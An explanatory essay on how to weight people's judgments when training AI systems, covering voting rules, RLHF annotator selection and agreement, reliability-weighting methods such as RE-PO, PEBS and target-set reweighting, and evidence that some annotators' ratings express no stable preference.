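This division fits how people usually treat advice. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* describes a man who wants to give to the charity that saves the most lives per dollar and asks a friend who works in the field which one it is. That seems normal, but it would seem odd if he slapped a colleague and his only defence was that the same friend had told him it was morally permissible.

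The main objection to giving experts more weight on means and everyone an equal say on ends is that somebody has to decide which questions are about means. If the expert says that the soup has too much salt, she may be predicting high blood pressure or reporting her taste. Recordings don't show which, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that no number of them would. Whoever classifies the questions can give the expert more power by calling a dispute about ends technical. Another objection is that if some people are better judges of ends, an equal say wastes what they know.

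### Separate models for separate groups

A learner can instead sort people into groups with similar aims and infer a reward function for each group. It then treats the fifth cook as a reliable member of a group that likes hot soup, and it can still use his skill at frying to inform the model for everybody else.

A consistent mistake can form a group too, because the learner can detect statistically that a person's choices follow a pattern, but not whether the person would endorse it. If the fifth cook adds chilli to 19 pots out of 20, his choices are about 20,000 times more likely under a model in which he prefers chilli than under one in which he tosses a coin. A preference would also explain the choices of the cook who always adds the cream too early far better than a coin toss would, so the learner would create a group of people who like curdled cream.

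Small groups also provide little data, and the joke ratings suggest how much shared experience the learner needs before it can sort people well. Even with a separate model for each group, the learner still needs a way to choose when everyone must share the same outcome.

### Voting on the result

For a single pot, the company could let people vote. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) recommends that developers draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. A voting rule makes explicit how much each person counts, whereas in a fitted reward function this may be hidden among thousands of parameters.

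The result can depend heavily on the rule. Suppose nine diners rank three soups:

| Diners | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Mild | Medium | Hot |
| 3 | Hot | Medium | Mild |
| 2 | Medium | Hot | Mild |

Mild soup wins if the company counts only first choices. In a run-off between the two soups with the most first choices, hot soup beats mild by 5 to 4. If each diner gives two points to a first choice and one to a second, medium soup wins with 11 points, against 8 each for the others. Medium also beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. All nine diners have an equal say under each of these rules, so equality alone doesn't determine which soup wins.

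Voting also treats every ballot as showing what the person wants. A diner who votes for the spicy soup because he misread the label counts as much as one who loves chilli, so the company still needs a way to correct mistakes before the vote.

The strongest objection to majority voting is that a permanent minority may never get its way. If the same five cooks vote on chilli every day and only the fifth wants it, he loses 4 to 1 every time, and his equal vote gets him no more than a weight of zero would. The strategy-proof rule that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied effectively follows a randomly chosen person. That would give the fifth cook spicy soup about one day in five, but on those days four people would eat soup they dislike.

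## Weighting the people who train language models

A language model has to serve people who disagree. Companies train it partly on human judgments, and the usual training formula treats those judgments as if one person had made them all.

Annotators are people paid to write, rank or score a model's outputs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022 and many later models have followed:

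1. Annotators write good answers to sample questions, and the model learns to imitate them. This is behavioural cloning.
2. Annotators compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers.
3. The language model practises, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from what it learned in the first stage.

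Comparisons are useful because choosing between two answers is often easier than writing an ideal one. For example, a person who asked for the name of South Africa's president preferred an answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to the two-word answer "Jacob Zuma". A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Training the reward model means finding the scores r that make this quantity as large as possible:

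(1/n) × Σ log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1 for everybody, and nothing in the formula identifies the annotator. If two-thirds of annotators prefer the first of two answers, the best-fitting difference in score is log 2 ≈ 0.69, the same as if one person had chosen the first answer two-thirds of the time. As in plain cloning, people who contribute more data have more influence. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring annotators' differences in expertise, attention and values can bias the scores. They think the central difficulty is deciding what to estimate, such as an average of everyone's preferences or a separate set for each group.

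### How companies choose annotators

The chip company NVIDIA has published a detailed account of how it selected annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages. Three to five people judged each pair of answers independently and gave a short reason. They could search the internet but not use language models.

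Other companies also use both general annotators and specialists. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts helped improve the model's answers to people in distress. By OpenAI's own measure, answers that fell short of its standards decreased by 65–80%. Anthropic hires workers through data-work platforms to choose between answers and test safety, according to a passage from its report on Claude Opus 4.8 that ConductAtlas reproduces. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists preference data.

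NVIDIA reported a weighted Cohen's κ of 0.89 for its annotators, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the team calculated it after keeping only the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropping pairs on which even those three differed widely. If two annotators rate the first answer much better because they noticed a factual error in the second, and the other three missed the error and mildly prefer the second, this filter deletes the two correct judgments. It can also make random choices look like agreement, because if five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three will choose the same one.

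Agreement is lower without such a filter. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, a February 2026 paper, three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was higher for law (κ = 0.50) than for the arts (0.35).

The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit on how well a model trained on these labels can do, but that depends on why the experts disagreed:

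- If one report is always better and the experts make independent mistakes at the same rate, each must be right about 83% of the time. A perfect model would then match the majority's choice 92% of the time.
- If the experts always agree on some pairs and in effect toss coins on the rest, 57% of pairs are coin tosses, and no model could match more than 71.4% of the majority's choices.

The rate of agreement is the same in both cases. Better experts would help in the first case, but there may be nothing for them to find in the second.

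Poor instructions can also cause disagreement. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, recommends checking the guidelines before experts see them. It cites a review in which 77% of human-evaluation guidelines had at least one common flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or an unclear scale. Giving less weight to an annotator confused by such a flaw would not fix the guidelines.

### Three annotators who split two to one

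Suppose three annotators compare answers A and B. The first is right 90% of the time and the other two 65% of the time, with independent mistakes. The first picks A and the others pick B. From even odds, Bayes' rule gives

odds of A = (0.9/0.1) ÷ (0.65/0.35)² = 9 ÷ 3.45 = 2.6

so A is better with probability 0.72. A majority vote would train the model to prefer B, and the standard formula would give A a probability of only 0.33.

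Two recent methods estimate the accuracies during or before training. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, calculate for each label the probability w that it is correct:

w = pη ÷ (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Here η is the annotator's estimated reliability, and p is the probability the language model currently gives to the same choice. Training pushes the model towards the label with weight w and away from it with weight 1 − w, and each annotator's reliability is re-estimated as the average w of their labels. With the accuracies in the example held fixed, the method settles on a probability of 0.64 for A. This is lower than 0.72 because the method estimates how often an error-free annotator would choose A, and allows that such annotators might disagree.

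The method treats the model's own preference as additional evidence. If the model already gives A a probability of 0.9, a vote for B from an annotator with η = 0.8 gets w = 0.31, so training treats that vote as mild evidence for A. Cao and colleagues prove that the method recovers annotators' true reliability if the model's preferences are already correct. If those preferences are wrong, the method could instead underrate the annotators who would have corrected them.

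Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, leave the language model out of the estimate. Their method first applies Dawid and Skene's procedure to three possible labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. It replaces the annotators' votes with the most probable label and discards ties. It then multiplies each comparison's training loss by

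weight = ½ × (tanh(s/λ) + 1), with s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

P is the share of the voters' total reliability behind one answer, and λ controls how sharply the weight responds. An even split gives s = 0 and unanimity gives s = 1, so with λ = 1 the weights run only from 0.50 to 0.88. Whatever the value of λ, no comparison can count more than twice as much as another.

In the example, leaving ties aside, the method correctly relabels the comparison as A. But the first annotator has only 0.9/2.2 = 41% of the total reliability, so the comparison looks almost evenly split and gets a weight of 0.51. If the first annotator were right 99% of the time, the probability of A would rise to 0.97, but the weight would stay at 0.51. This happens because the formula adds accuracies instead of log-odds.

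The experimental results are consistent with the weights being weak. Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MultiPref, which contains 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers over those of an older GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
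|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the comparisons that annotators were least sure of | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Loss weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Re-estimated labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The weights helped little without the new labels. The relabelling also raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, so part of its benefit may come from removing unclear comparisons. On Arena-Hard, dropping the comparisons that annotators were unsure about worked almost as well as re-estimating the labels.

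The reliability scores are uncertain too. Many of the lowest scores belonged to people who had labelled very few comparisons. The score also averages accuracy over the three labels, so somebody who always picks the better answer but never declares a tie can't score above 0.67. A second dataset, HelpSteer2, didn't identify its annotators, so the team treated all the judgments listed first as one person's, all those listed second as another's, and so on. Results improved there as well, sometimes by more than on MultiPref, but this can't be good evidence that finding reliable individuals caused the improvement.

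### Correcting each rater's scale

When annotators give scores instead of choosing between answers, they may agree on which answer is better and still use very different numbers. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this after the reward model has been trained. Each person's rating is modelled as

rating = a × the reward model's score + b + random error

where b is the person's baseline and a is how strongly their ratings respond to quality. An estimate based on a few ratings is noisy, so PEBS moves each person's a and b part of the way towards the average rater's, a technique called partial pooling:

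corrected value = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × average, with ω = τ²/(τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values between people and V is the sampling variance of this person's estimate. Multiplying by ω is the same compromise as moving part of the way from equal weights. Suppose people's baselines have a standard deviation of 10 points and a single rating has a random error of 20. After four ratings, V = 20²/4 = 100 and ω = 0.5, so PEBS corrects by 6 points for somebody who seems to rate 12 points too high. After 16 ratings, ω is 0.8 and the correction is 9.6 points.

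Raj tested this on 1,394 people in the PRISM collection of chatbot ratings. Using one correction for everybody predicted people's other ratings with a typical error of 25.5 points out of 100. Separate corrections without pooling reduced the error to 23.7, and PEBS reduced it to 23.3, an improvement of 8.6% over the single correction. Most of that improvement came from correcting the baselines, which gave 7.5% on its own, while correcting only the response to quality gave 0.7%.

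PEBS doesn't change which of two answers a person is predicted to prefer, because raising or stretching all of someone's scores leaves their order the same. Accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with and without it. The correction matters when training uses the size of a score. Raj also relabelled the comparisons with corrected scores and retrained two language models. Accuracy on comparisons by people outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points in one run of a Llama model and by an average of 12.9 points over seven runs of a Mistral model.

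However, the method made predictions worse for 28% of the people in PRISM. On average it needs at least five ratings per person, and with about three it does worse than the single correction. On MultiPref, where people choose the better answer instead of giving a score out of 100, the improvement was only 0.5%. On HelpSteer2's coherence scores, the result depended on the underlying language model, with a 42% improvement for one and an error nearly three times as large for another. Partial pooling also moves the estimates for people with few ratings closest to the average, so Raj recommends checking how it affects minorities.

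### Weighting comparisons against a trusted set

Any annotator can judge some comparisons correctly and others incorrectly, so *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) assigns a reliability score to each comparison instead of each person. This works only if most comparisons are reliable, because the method identifies unreliable ones by how poorly they fit the rest.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, replace that assumption with a small set of trusted comparisons, called the target set. They look for the weights wᵢ that do best on the target set after training on the whole collection:

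1. Start with every weight at 1 and train a reward model on Σ wᵢ × (loss on comparison i).
2. Measure the model's loss on the target set, and calculate how a slightly larger weight on each comparison would have changed it.
3. Raise the weights that would have helped, lower the others, but never below zero, and train again.

The training data were 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. One target set contained 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding, and the team kept another 6,796 for testing. The weights substantially reduced the loss on the test comparisons, from 0.663 to 0.557, but the starting point was poor, since always guessing 50–50 gives a loss of 0.693. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the preferred answers rose from 51.5% to 57.3%.

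Reweighting comparisons worked better than dropping them, reaching a loss of 0.578, while the best data-selection method reached 0.619. A small target set was enough to guide the weights. For every number of science comparisons the team tried, it got the best results when it set aside 250 as the target set and trained on the rest.

The weights also mostly undid the harm from mixing in comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversaries. Without weights, adding 110,000 labels from a Gemini model to 45,000 human labels did not improve on the human labels alone, but with weights the mixture did best.

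To handle new data, Driss and colleagues also trained a simple rule that predicts a comparison's weight from the text of the question and the two answers. The rule doesn't use the annotator's identity, so it can learn that certain kinds of coding comparisons are useful but not that a particular annotator is careless. The method also requires trusting the people who choose the target set. Like the chef who rates a few soup recordings, they determine which other judgments count.

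### Answers that express no stable preference

All these methods assume that annotators have preferences to find. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is often false, especially when a question involves values. Psychologists and survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that small changes in wording can change the answers. The paper distinguishes four kinds of response:

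- **Non-attitudes.** The person has no preference but has to answer. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- **Constructed preferences.** The person makes up their mind on the spot, depending on what they happen to notice. Somebody rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time.
- **Measurement artefacts.** The person misreads the task or the scale.
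- **Genuine preferences.** The person has a real view, although it may still be somewhat unsettled.

The distinction matters for weighting because even a sophisticated model of noise cannot recover an opinion from a non-attitude. Weights based on agreement may also miss non-attitudes, because people with no opinion can all favour the same wording.

To look for such responses, Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings that the same person gave to the same or similar content. In PRISM, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs with near-identical content. They classified 44 of these conflicts with identical content, and judged 57% to be non-attitudes and 32% constructed preferences. These percentages cover only the conflicts, so they don't mean that most of PRISM is noise. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which content could support a real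 preference.

In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between requests that meant the same thing. One person gave a score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. But this test used only seven pairs of requests, three of them equivalent, and one researcher decided what each pair meant.

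The paper claims that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. In the appendix, however, 17 verdicts change when only the more consistent half of annotators vote, and 11 change when only the less consistent half do. Since both selections change verdicts, some changes may come from borderline requests rather than from removing bad judgments.

The measure of inconsistency behind this claim is also doubtful. It is based on how much a person's ratings vary within a topic, such as self-harm, relative to how much they vary over random requests. Someone who carefully gives mild requests a 20 and dangerous ones a 90 therefore looks less consistent than someone who gives every request on the topic a 90. This could help explain why the "consistent" annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average.

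Ghafouri and colleagues propose checks at three levels of cost:

| Level | What annotators do | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Judge 5–8% of items again, at least 20 items later | 5–10% |
| Targeted | Also judge reworded versions of 10–15% of items | 15–25% |
| Research | Repeat 20–30% of items after one or two weeks, with interviews and comparisons between groups | 50% or more |

A company could then exclude inconsistent answers or give them less weight. The light version uses 15 to 20 repeated items per person. Like a short test of skill, it can identify people who answer almost at random, but it can't rank the others.

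Asking people the same question twice can also show how much disagreement to expect between annotators. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same 75 pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. When people change their own judgments this often, a similar rate of disagreement between annotators doesn't show that they want different things. The team therefore tested models only on pairs where participants had called one answer much better.

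An annotator can be consistent and still give invalid answers. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass every repeat test, even if the company meant "informative". It is also hard to predict who will be inconsistent, since age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency.

So far, researchers have tested these checks mainly on existing data, along with a small survey in which about 13% of annotators rated equivalent content inconsistently. The checks can find contradictory answers, but Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether removing or down-weighting those answers produces a better reward model.

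### Agreement and independent outcomes

A method that discounts dissenting annotators will score well when it is tested on agreement with the others, so how much each result shows depends on what it was compared with.

| Result | What it was compared with |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' κ of 0.89 | Other annotators, after removing outliers |
| Cao and colleagues' and Huang and colleagues' win rates | The preferences of an AI judge |
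| Raj's 8.6% improvement | The same person's other ratings |
| Driss and colleagues' lower loss in science and coding | Qualified annotators' labels and verified answers |

Only the last result includes an independent outcome, and only partly, because the test set mixes verified answers with human judgments and the paper reports one loss for both. An AI judge is separate from the annotators, but it has its own preferences, and a model can score higher with it without giving more correct answers. Raj's comparison is a good test of whether PEBS describes how a person uses the scale, but it doesn't test whether that person judges well.

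For questions with checkable answers, a company could train one reward model with annotators weighted and one with them unweighted, then compare how often each scores the correct answer higher. Advice and other open-ended answers are harder to test, but users could report later whether an answer had helped. An annotator who chose the more useful advice would then get credit for it even if everyone else had preferred the other answer.
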